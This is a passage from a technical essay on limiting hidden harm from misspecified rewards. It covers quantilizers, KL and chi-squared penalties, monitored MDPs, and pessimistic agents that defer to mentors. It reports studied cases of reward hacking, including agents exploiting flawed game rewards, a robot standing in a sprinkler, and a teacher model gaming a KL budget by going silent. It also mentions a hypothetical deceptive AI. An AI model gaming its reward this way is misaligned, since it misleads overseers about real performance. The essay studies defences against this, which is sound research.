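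Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction q of the base policy's behaviour makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times the base policy's average harm, wherever the harm lies.

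No strategy offers a better guarantee against hidden harm than a quantilizer for the same reward. If a strategy makes an action t times as likely as the base policy does, and that action causes all of the hidden harm, the strategy does t times the base policy's harm. So to guarantee at most 1/q times the base policy's harm, a strategy must never raise an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. It earns the most reward under this cap by raising the best-scoring actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

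Suppose the feed with ten ranking rules has used each rule equally often, and we know that the average hidden harm is 1 point per session. The per-session harms of the ten rules then add up to 10 points. In the worst case, one of the rules that the new policy uses causes all 10.

| Policy | Rules used | Task reward | Worst hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
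| q = 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| q = 0.2 | 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Full maximization | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The guarantee is highest, at 6, when q is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5. When the designer knew only a ceiling on each rule's cost, the cautious choice was still rule 10, because every rule might be at the ceiling. Knowing the average cost excludes that possibility, so spreading sessions over several good rules limits the damage. A simpler way to spread them is to draw two rules at random and use the better one. This earns 7.15 with a worst cost of 1.9, while a quantilizer with the same worst cost earns 7.85.

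The best q depends on the average harm. It would be 0.2 if the average were 0.2 instead of 1, and 0.8 if the average were 3. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, objects that nobody has explained how to estimate the average harm or choose an acceptable risk. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the feed, the logs would record only the reward rising from 8 to 9.5 to 10 as q fell.

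*Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This is safe only if most of the apples are good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tests a version of the idea on a simulated grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and between one and four goal squares were worth 0.9. An ordinary Q-learning agent settled on the false square and earned almost no true reward. The quantilizer explored the grid, then picked at random among the squares whose observed reward was above a threshold. Depending on the threshold, it earned an average of 0.67 to 0.77 with four goal squares, but only 0.05 to 0.38 with one.

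There is some disagreement about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. An agent that wants only a good enough result might still build a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if building one would be highly unusual under its base policy. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. The 1/q bound suggests both are partly right. If people doing the job launch an unrestricted optimizer in one task out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so in as many as one in 100.

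### Hidden benefits

The proof requires hidden effects to be harmful or neutral, but people also do good that no reward records. A chronological ranking rule might show flood warnings that few people click on. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, therefore splits performance into an explicit reward U, which the system can see, and an implicit reward I, which it can't see and which may be positive or negative. The only other information is that the implicit reward averages at least −k in human demonstrations, on the theory that a teacher who leaves something out of the reward must at least demonstrate it properly. Carey calls this a *robust reward problem* and looks for the strategy S with the best guaranteed performance:

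$$\max_{S}\;\min_{I:\;\mathbb{E}_D[I]\,\ge\,-k}\;\mathbb{E}_S[U+I]$$

The answer depends on how large the hidden effects can be. The last column applies it to the ten rules, with k = 1.

| Hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits limited, harms unlimited | A quantilizer | No hidden benefits: q = 0.5 guarantees 6 |
| Harms limited, benefits unlimited | Maximization or imitation | Harm at most 3: rule 10 guarantees 7 |
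| Neither limited | Imitation | Imitation guarantees 4.5 |

In the second case, rule 1 might do 17 points of unrecorded good while every other rule does the full 3 points of harm, so the average is still −1. Avoiding rule 10 then doesn't help, because the other high-scoring rules are just as harmful and score lower. If a rule could do as much as 8 points of harm, choosing rule 10 would guarantee only 2 points, and imitation would be better.

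When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, any departure from the base policy is risky. The new policy uses some rule more often and another less often. The first rule might be enormously harmful, and the second rule's benefits might be all that kept the old average tolerable.

Even modest hidden benefits reduce what a quantilizer can guarantee. If rules can have up to 2 points of hidden benefit, the best choice is q = 0.8, which guarantees 4.75. That is only 0.25 more than imitation guarantees, so there is little reason to use a quantilizer in this case.

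### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games by training neural networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but it was rewarded for how far right it was. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but it was rewarded for how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, and Carey assumed the designer would dislike a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever.

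Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games and performed badly by the true measure. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three, but somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q did not. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for reinforcement learning in all three games but for imitation only in Hopper.

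Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee for quantilizers applied, because the hidden effect there could only be harmful. The result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation in any particular game. Carey also points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and that the networks copied it imperfectly. A small q leaves even fewer examples. The best 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings and about 4 of the 380 pinball recordings.

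### Ten steps in a row

A guarantee for one choice weakens quickly over a sequence of choices. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer can double an action's probability at each step, so a sequence of ten actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. If the base policy produces a disastrous sequence once in a million runs, the quantilizer might produce it about once in a thousand.

This problem arises when harm depends on a combination of steps. For example, a coding agent usually does no harm by deleting an old copy of a file or by overwriting the current version, but if it does both, the data is lost. If each step's harm instead depends only on the action taken at that step, the total harm at most doubles.

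One remedy is to quantilize once, over complete ten-step plans, which brings the factor back to 1/q but requires a way to find good plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, suggests sampling many answers from a language model and keeping the best. An agent needs about 1,024 samples to find a plan in the top 1/1,024, and each further halving of q doubles that number. The essay concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over the language model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour at all. That seems the fairer comparison, although the agent still needs just as many samples.

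### Penalties on statistical distance

Developers of chat models commonly use a softer method. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its behaviour before this training. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For a trained policy π and a base policy D, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}$$

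KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and its unit is the *nat*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes reward r(a) minus β times this divergence:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;D(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

The tilted policy is the base policy with probability shifted towards high-reward actions. In the ten-rule feed, setting β to about 2.7 gives an average reward of 8, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.5. The tilted policy uses rule 10 in 31% of sessions, so its hidden cost can reach 3.1 points, compared with 2 for the quantilizer.

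A tilt also strengthens anything the reward overvalues. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward that depends partly on whether an answer is acceptable and partly on something spurious, and gives an example in which training makes acceptable answers rarer. Suppose a model gives candid and flattering answers equally often, and the reward is 0.6 for a candid answer and 0.8 for a flattering one. The share of candid answers falls from 50% to 45% with β = 1, and to 12% with β = 0.1.

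The more serious weakness is that a small KL doesn't imply a small increase in harm. If the base policy takes an action once in a billion times, and that action does a billion points of harm, it adds only 1 point to the base policy's average harm. A new policy that takes this action 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL of only 0.15 nats, but its average harm is about 10 million points. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a larger KL, 0.69 nats, yet it at most doubles the average harm.

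KL misses this because it counts the logarithm of the increase in probability, and the logarithm of ten million is only 16. The *chi-squared divergence* doesn't take a logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-D(a))^2}{D(a)}$$

In the same example it is about 100,000. It also gives a limit on the extra harm. Let c̄ be the average cost under the base policy. The probabilities of each policy add up to 1, so subtracting c̄ from every cost leaves the difference between the two policies unchanged, and the extra cost is

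$$\sum_a(\pi(a)-D(a))\,(c(a)-\bar c)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)-D(a)}{\sqrt{D(a)}}\cdot\sqrt{D(a)}\,(c(a)-\bar c)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. Here the first sum of squares is the chi-squared divergence and the second is the variance of the cost under the base policy, so

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D)\cdot\mathrm{Var}_D(c)}$$

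For a quantilizer with q = 0.5 in the ten-rule feed, the chi-squared divergence is 1. If five rules cost 0.5 and the other five cost 1.5, the variance is 0.25, so the extra cost is at most 0.5. The total is at most 1.5, which is tighter than the quantilizer theorem's limit of 2. If one rule costs 10 and the rest cost nothing, the variance is 9 and the bound allows a total of 4, which is looser than the theorem's limit. The chi-squared bound is therefore useful to a designer who knows that hidden costs don't vary much. This is harder to establish than the average cost, because a rare disaster can dominate the variance and never appear in a sample.

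### Rewards that correlate with true value

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the same inequality in *Correlated Proxies* to derive a guarantee about true value. They assume that task reward and true value have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Designers choose many rewards because of such a correlation. A traffic engineer may reward average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A system that optimizes speed can break this correlation, for example by blocking the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway move freely.

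If Δ is the change from the base policy and σ the standard deviation under it, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{reward}}}{\sigma_{\text{reward}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the ten rules' rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with their true values. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then improves true value by at least 0.34 standard deviations, and one with q = 0.2 by at least 0.24. Always using rule 10 might reduce true value. With a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed improvement at q = 0.5 is almost zero. To find the correlation, someone has to measure true value, but only for a sample of what the system already does.

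The divergence in this theorem compares both the actions two policies take and the situations they lead to. Developers of chat models usually compare only actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement over many steps. In their example of a simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks close to it, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

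They compared penalties in five settings where the reward was flawed. The pandemic simulation's reward, for example, left out the political cost of some decisions. The diabetes reward favoured cheap treatment over the patient's health. A tomato-watering robot in a gridworld could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered. In the chat setting, a small reward model supplied the reward and a larger one stood in for true value. Each cell gives the median true value from five training runs, and higher is better.

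| Setting | Base policy | Reward only | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training on reward alone did worse than the base policy in every setting. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy every time, while the KL penalty on actions made no real difference in the pandemic and diabetes settings. The two penalties performed similarly for the chat model, where each episode ends after one answer, so penalizing actions is the same as penalizing situations. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

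These figures are for the best of several penalty sizes, which the researchers could identify because they could measure true value in their simulations. The theorem suggests a penalty size, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation. Staying close to a mediocre base policy also limits the gains. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained directly on true value scored −2.65, far better than any penalized policy.

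### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the base policy does nothing terrible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true value plus an error and ask how often the base policy runs into very large errors. The error is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare only slowly. Suppose the error exceeds any large t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 10/t gains about 10 points of average reward without doing anything useful. Its KL from the base policy is about 0.08 nats if t is 1,000, and about 0.00015 nats if t is a million.

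So there are policies with arbitrarily high reward, almost no divergence from the base policy and no more true value than it has. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, which is a strong word for a lack of improvement. They also prove that if true value and the error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. They acknowledge that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

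They examined two reward models for chat and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models scored extremely highly. A policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would gain about 0.03 points of reward, but its KL would exceed 13 nats, so a KL penalty would easily discourage it. Rewards from other sources might behave differently, since heavy tails are common in the real world. Capping the reward prevents this failure but does not limit hidden harm.

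### Staying near an imitator

The base policy is often itself a neural network that has learned to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator doesn't necessarily keep a system close to the people. Suppose an excellent imitator gives a probability of one in a million to an action people never take, because it hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can multiply that probability by up to 1,000, so it could take the action one time in a thousand. A limit set at any finite multiple of the people's own probability would prevent this, because that probability is zero.

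Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator has no data on how people would respond, so it can't rule out that they would start behaving in some simple new way. An agent can wait for such an event and then switch to a policy that earns almost the maximum reward. The total KL this requires depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the event and the reward, and not directly on how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simplest events that are still unprecedented become more complicated, but extremely slowly.

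The researchers looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total KL in a conversation to 10 or 20 nats. The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Becoming silent used a lot of KL, but staying silent used hardly any, because after several empty turns, a language model predicts more of them. The agent with 10 nats did the same with moderate success.

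A policy within 10 nats of a base policy can routinely do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them. Another language model rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

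Making the conversation longer, with the same total budget, reduced the KL per word but didn't make silence less frequent. Developers should watch the total KL, since a low average per word can hide one large change at the start. The experiment supports only the claim that a KL budget lets an agent push an imitator into simple behaviour that the people it learned from would hardly ever show. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure in their theorem.

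### When the base policy is harmful

All of these guarantees are relative to the base policy. If the existing feed's average hidden cost were 6 points per session instead of 1, imitation would be worth −0.5, and no q would guarantee anything better. The designer should then switch the feed off. With a KL penalty, the tilt depends only on reward, so among answers that earn the same reward, the harmful proportion is the same as under the base policy.

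A designer therefore needs evidence about the base policy's average harm, which is easier to get than a list of harmful actions. For example, the experiments that paid people to stay off Facebook estimated the existing product's average effect, but they measured benefits and harms together. A small net effect could mean that both are small, or that a large harm and a large benefit cancel out. In the second case, Carey's results favour imitation unless someone can limit the size of the benefits or the harms.

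If no record of trusted behaviour exists, the designer has to construct a base policy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to describe how a good person would do the task, but the model might describe someone who only believes they are good. A smaller q also selects less typical answers, and the essay warns that these might include the work of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Reviewers who read a few hundred ordinary answers would probably never see such an answer.

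Behaviour that is tolerable from people may also become intolerable when a machine does much more of it, as with the coding agent that submits 500 changes overnight. A programmer might have written any one of those changes, but each does more harm alongside the others than it would have done alone. The 1/q bound doesn't cover this, because it assumes that an action does the same harm however often the system takes it.

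## Assuming the worst and asking for help

Assuming the worst about all ten ranking rules lowers every score equally, so rule 10 still comes first. Pessimism becomes useful once somebody has checked some of the rules. Suppose reviewers have found rules 1 to 6 harmless, but each of the others could do up to 10 points of harm per session. In the worst case, rule 6 is worth 6, rule 7 is worth −3 and rule 10 is worth 0, so a pessimist picks rule 6. If the reviewers later find rule 10 harmless too, the pessimist switches to it.

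A learning system can do some of this checking itself, by going where feedback is available or by asking a person what to do.

### When only some rewards are visible

A *monitored Markov decision process* adds a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees the reward for its last action. Kazemipour and colleagues compare the monitor to a human supervisor. When the supervisor leaves, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its actions are still as good or bad as before. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for instance by accepting a penalty to switch on a sensor. "Reward" here includes any harm, so it corresponds to true value. The monitor must be *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the correct reward or a blank.

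If the agent can see each reward in at least some circumstances, it can eventually learn the best policy. If some rewards are never visible, the goal is the *minimax-optimal* policy, the one that would be best if those rewards had the lowest possible value.

For example, an agent can go up to find gold, right to meet a snake, or left to something it can never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. Going left has a higher expected value than the gold only if the chance of treasure is above about 92%. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold even when that chance is 99%, and so gives up 0.79 points on average.

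The algorithm that Kazemipour and colleagues propose starts from a common exploration method, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action. The bonus shrinks as the agent sees that action's reward more often, so the agent tries unfamiliar actions until it knows their rewards. But if an action's reward is never visible, its bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps trying that action forever.

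They therefore give the lowest possible reward to any action whose reward the agent has never seen. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent now avoids actions whose rewards it could have seen with some persistence. To correct that, they reserve some episodes for observation, in which the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it hasn't seen yet. After n failed attempts to see an action's reward, it uses the highest chance of success that is still plausible:

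$$\mu = 1-e^{-b/n}$$

A larger b makes the agent more persistent. With b = 3, the plausible chance is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up and treats the action as bad.

With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number is proportional to

$$\frac{S\,A\,H}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{5}\,\rho}$$

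S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, H is the length of the longest episode, and γ is the discount. Among rewards that can be seen at all, ρ is the smallest chance of seeing one. If the monitor shows a reward only one time in 20, the limit is 20 times as high as when the monitor always shows it. Kazemipour and colleagues prove in a simpler setting that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

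They tested the algorithm in a grid with gold, treasure, a snake and several squares that carried a hidden 10-point penalty. Pushing a button turned on monitoring, which deducted 0.2 points per step but never revealed the hidden penalties. The agent learned to reach the treasure while avoiding both the snake and the penalty squares, even when monitoring worked only 5% of the time. An earlier method by Parisi and colleagues, which explores by sending the agent to whatever it has tried least often, kept crossing the penalty squares because it had started with random guesses about their rewards that no observation could correct. The new algorithm did better in 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well in the other five.

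These worlds are small enough for the agent to count its visits to every square. The secret squares were harmful, so the test favoured pessimism. The agent also learns that a snake is bad by meeting it, which is acceptable in a grid but would not be acceptable if the agent were performing surgery.

### A cost that is hidden for every action

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem *hopeless* if every policy is optimal under some set of rewards that fits what the agent can see. The feed with ten ranking rules is hopeless in this sense. If rule 1 did no harm, rule 2 did 1 point of harm, and so on up to 9 points for rule 10, every rule would have a net value of 1, so every policy would be optimal. Observation episodes can't help, because no action reveals the harm.

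Another problem is that a real feed's log contains no blanks. An algorithm that assumes the log is accurate will treat a harmful session as fully observed and apply no pessimism to it. To use this kind of pessimism, designers have to mark which harms nobody has measured.

### Plants, cacti and unfamiliar plants

Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied whether an agent can guess the rewards it can't see. A simulated robot waters plants in a room where only the left half is monitored. It earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for overwatering. A neural network learned these rewards from the left half, and the robot then watered plants properly in both halves. A strictly pessimistic robot would not have watered the plants on the right, because it would have assumed the worst about watering them.

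The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where the robot lost a point for each watering but never saw the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants there, although the cacti looked different in its data.

A more cautious version trained 500 networks from different random starting points. It repeatedly sampled ten of them and improved the policy according to whichever of the ten predicted the worst result. This reduced the watering of one unfamiliar kind of plant by about 80%, and of another, which the robot had rarely watered anyway, by about 60%. Ordinary plants got slightly more water than before.

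In this last experiment, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, so the networks were trained on examples where watering was harmful. If every example had been an ordinary plant, the networks might all have predicted that cacti need water, and sampling the worst of ten would then have changed little.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that is pessimistic about how the world works. It starts with a large set of possible models and assigns each a probability, which it updates as it observes more. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It scores each plan by the worst result that any of the selected models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

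Suppose the robot in the room with the vase gives 95% probability to a model in which breaking the vase has no consequences. It gives 4% to a model that is identical except that all reward stops once the vase breaks, and 1% to others. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The straight route is worth 0.6 in the first model and 0 in the second, while the detour is worth 0.4 in both. An agent that averages over the models goes straight. A pessimist with β = 0.9 does too, because the first model alone covers more than 90% of the probability. With β = 0.98, the pessimist must keep both models, and it takes the detour because the straight route is worth 0 in the worst case.

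Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a *mentor*, a person or a trusted policy that can act in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds that of its own best plan by more than a random margin. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the agent calculates a value of 0.6 for the mentor and 0.4 for its own best plan, it defers 10% of the time. It always defers if each of its own plans might earn nothing.

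Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has never happened. If w is the starting probability of the model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward afterwards, then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

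In the vase example, w is 0.04, so a β of 0.98 guarantees only 50% and a β of 0.9996 guarantees 99%. If w were one in a million, a 99% guarantee would need a β of 0.99999999.

The proof relies on the same ambiguity that prevents reward logs from revealing hidden harms. Until the vase breaks, the true model and the model in which breakage is disastrous predict the same observations, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the possible disaster into account. Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance, or even be able to recognize it, provided that the agent's set of models includes one that detects it.

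This protection is stronger than staying statistically close to an imitator of people, which still allows behaviour that people would hardly ever show. A pessimist with β close enough to 1 will, with high probability, never take an action that the mentor would never take. It can still improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1 point, and tails, which earns half a point. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

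The agent has to track every model in an enormous set, which no computer can do unless the set is very simple. The theorems about reward and deferral also describe only what happens eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

The agent also gives up some reward, because the theorem applies to every unprecedented event, including good ones. A cautious enough research assistant would probably never use a new method, however promising, unless the mentor had used it first. A lower β reduces this loss but also weakens the safety guarantee.

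### Why a learner needs help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A learner that has to find out by trying cannot recover if it picks wrong. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, or that the learner already knows enough to stay safe. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor instead.

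Their approach grew out of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). In that paper's model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never sees these probabilities. Its only feedback comes from asking a mentor what they would do. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero over a long run while the learner asks about a smaller and smaller share of situations.

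The first result is that, in general, a learner that asks less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group reveals nothing about the others. A learner that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, the learner has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

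The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The other assumption, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action y in situation x, πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action there, and the right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L.

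The algorithm keeps a list of policies the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted the mentor's answers well. It asks the mentor some questions at random to keep these weights accurate. It also asks before taking an action if the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

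How often the learner must ask depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. The guarantee allows questions in a share of situations that shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(4n+2)}$$

where T is the length of the run. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a learner with one feature gets down to asking in 10% of situations after a million steps. With ten features, it needs 10⁴² steps. These are worst-case limits, and a practical system might need far fewer questions, but the theory alone doesn't promise independence to a robot with a camera.

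The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many situations and no resets. The average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's goes to zero, and the agent again asks for help a falling share of the time. The algorithm that avoids catastrophe needs no change. Because it never observes the quantity it protects, its guarantee has to hold for every payoff that satisfies local generalization, so the same closeness to the mentor can also benefit rewards.

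Local generalization is least convincing where small differences matter a great deal. A coding agent can use almost the same command to empty a temporary file as to empty the only copy of the customer records. The distance measure has to place these situations far apart, or the agent won't ask for help. The plant-watering robot failed this way when it treated a cactus like any other plant. Plaut and colleagues don't require a particular distance measure, and suggest using existing software for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the measure still has to reflect the differences that matter for safety.

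### What standard safe reinforcement learning needs

Some recent methods come with guarantees against any violations during training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs stays within the cost limits. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards, so that it explores, and pessimistic estimates of costs.

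The algorithm observes a noisy measurement of each cost at every step. It also starts with a policy whose costs are known and strictly below the limits. For a self-driving car, this could be a simple controller that keeps to strict speed limits and prioritizes avoiding collisions. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, a modified version of the algorithm can estimate them and still avoid violations. If the designer knows neither, some violations may occur while the algorithm looks for a safe policy, but their total stays below a fixed amount however long training continues.

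*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that draws many plausible models of how the world responds to actions, and runs a policy only if it meets a cost limit slightly stricter than the real one in all of them. In two simulated balancing tasks, the algorithm stayed within the real limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not. The algorithm also taught a small remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, using energy lost in collisions as the cost. It requires a cost function, a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. The paper calls safety "generally ill-posed" without such prior knowledge.

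The methods differ mainly in what information they need.

| Method | Information about costs | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A measurement at every step | A safe policy, and preferably its costs |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A known cost function | A rough model and a safe policy |
| Kazemipour and colleagues | Rewards that include harm, when visible | The lowest possible reward |
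| Cohen and Hutter | None beyond the reward | A mentor, and a set of models that includes the real world |
| Plaut and colleagues | None | A mentor, a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity |

A guarantee of no violations covers only the costs that someone has specified. In the standard setup, it also limits only the average cost, so the system could still occasionally break a vase.

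### Harms the mentor can't see

A mentor can protect people from a harm without knowing about the harm. If a porter always takes the detour out of habit, an agent that learns from the porter will spare the vase, even if neither knows that it is fragile. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also covers disasters that nobody can recognize, as long as the mentor doesn't cause them.

Asking a mentor for help gives no protection against harm the mentor causes unknowingly. If the mentor is a driver who doesn't know that their route disturbs a residential street, asking more questions will only teach the agent that route sooner. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so if the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding some catastrophe, the guarantee is only that the agent's chance approaches 60%. They suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be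 better not to build the application.

Pessimism about unprecedented events helps with some harms of scale. If no programmer has ever submitted 500 changes in one night, a sufficiently pessimistic coding agent probably won't be the first to do so. A learner that relies on similar situations may ask for help, but only if its description of a situation includes the number of changes it has already submitted. Otherwise, the five-hundredth submission looks the same as the first, and the learner has no reason to ask.

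The theorem also does not cover the mentor's own actions. An agent could leave a system in a state where the mentor's next routine command destroys data. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that a mentor may not recognize sequences of actions that lead to failure.

A supervisor who misses a harm can be worse than no supervisor if the agent assumes the worst only when a reward is missing. If a reviewer who sees only the merged file gives full marks to the agent that emptied the source file, the agent observes a high reward and has no reason to be cautious next time. If the reviewer had been away, the reward would have been missing, and the agent would have assumed the worst.
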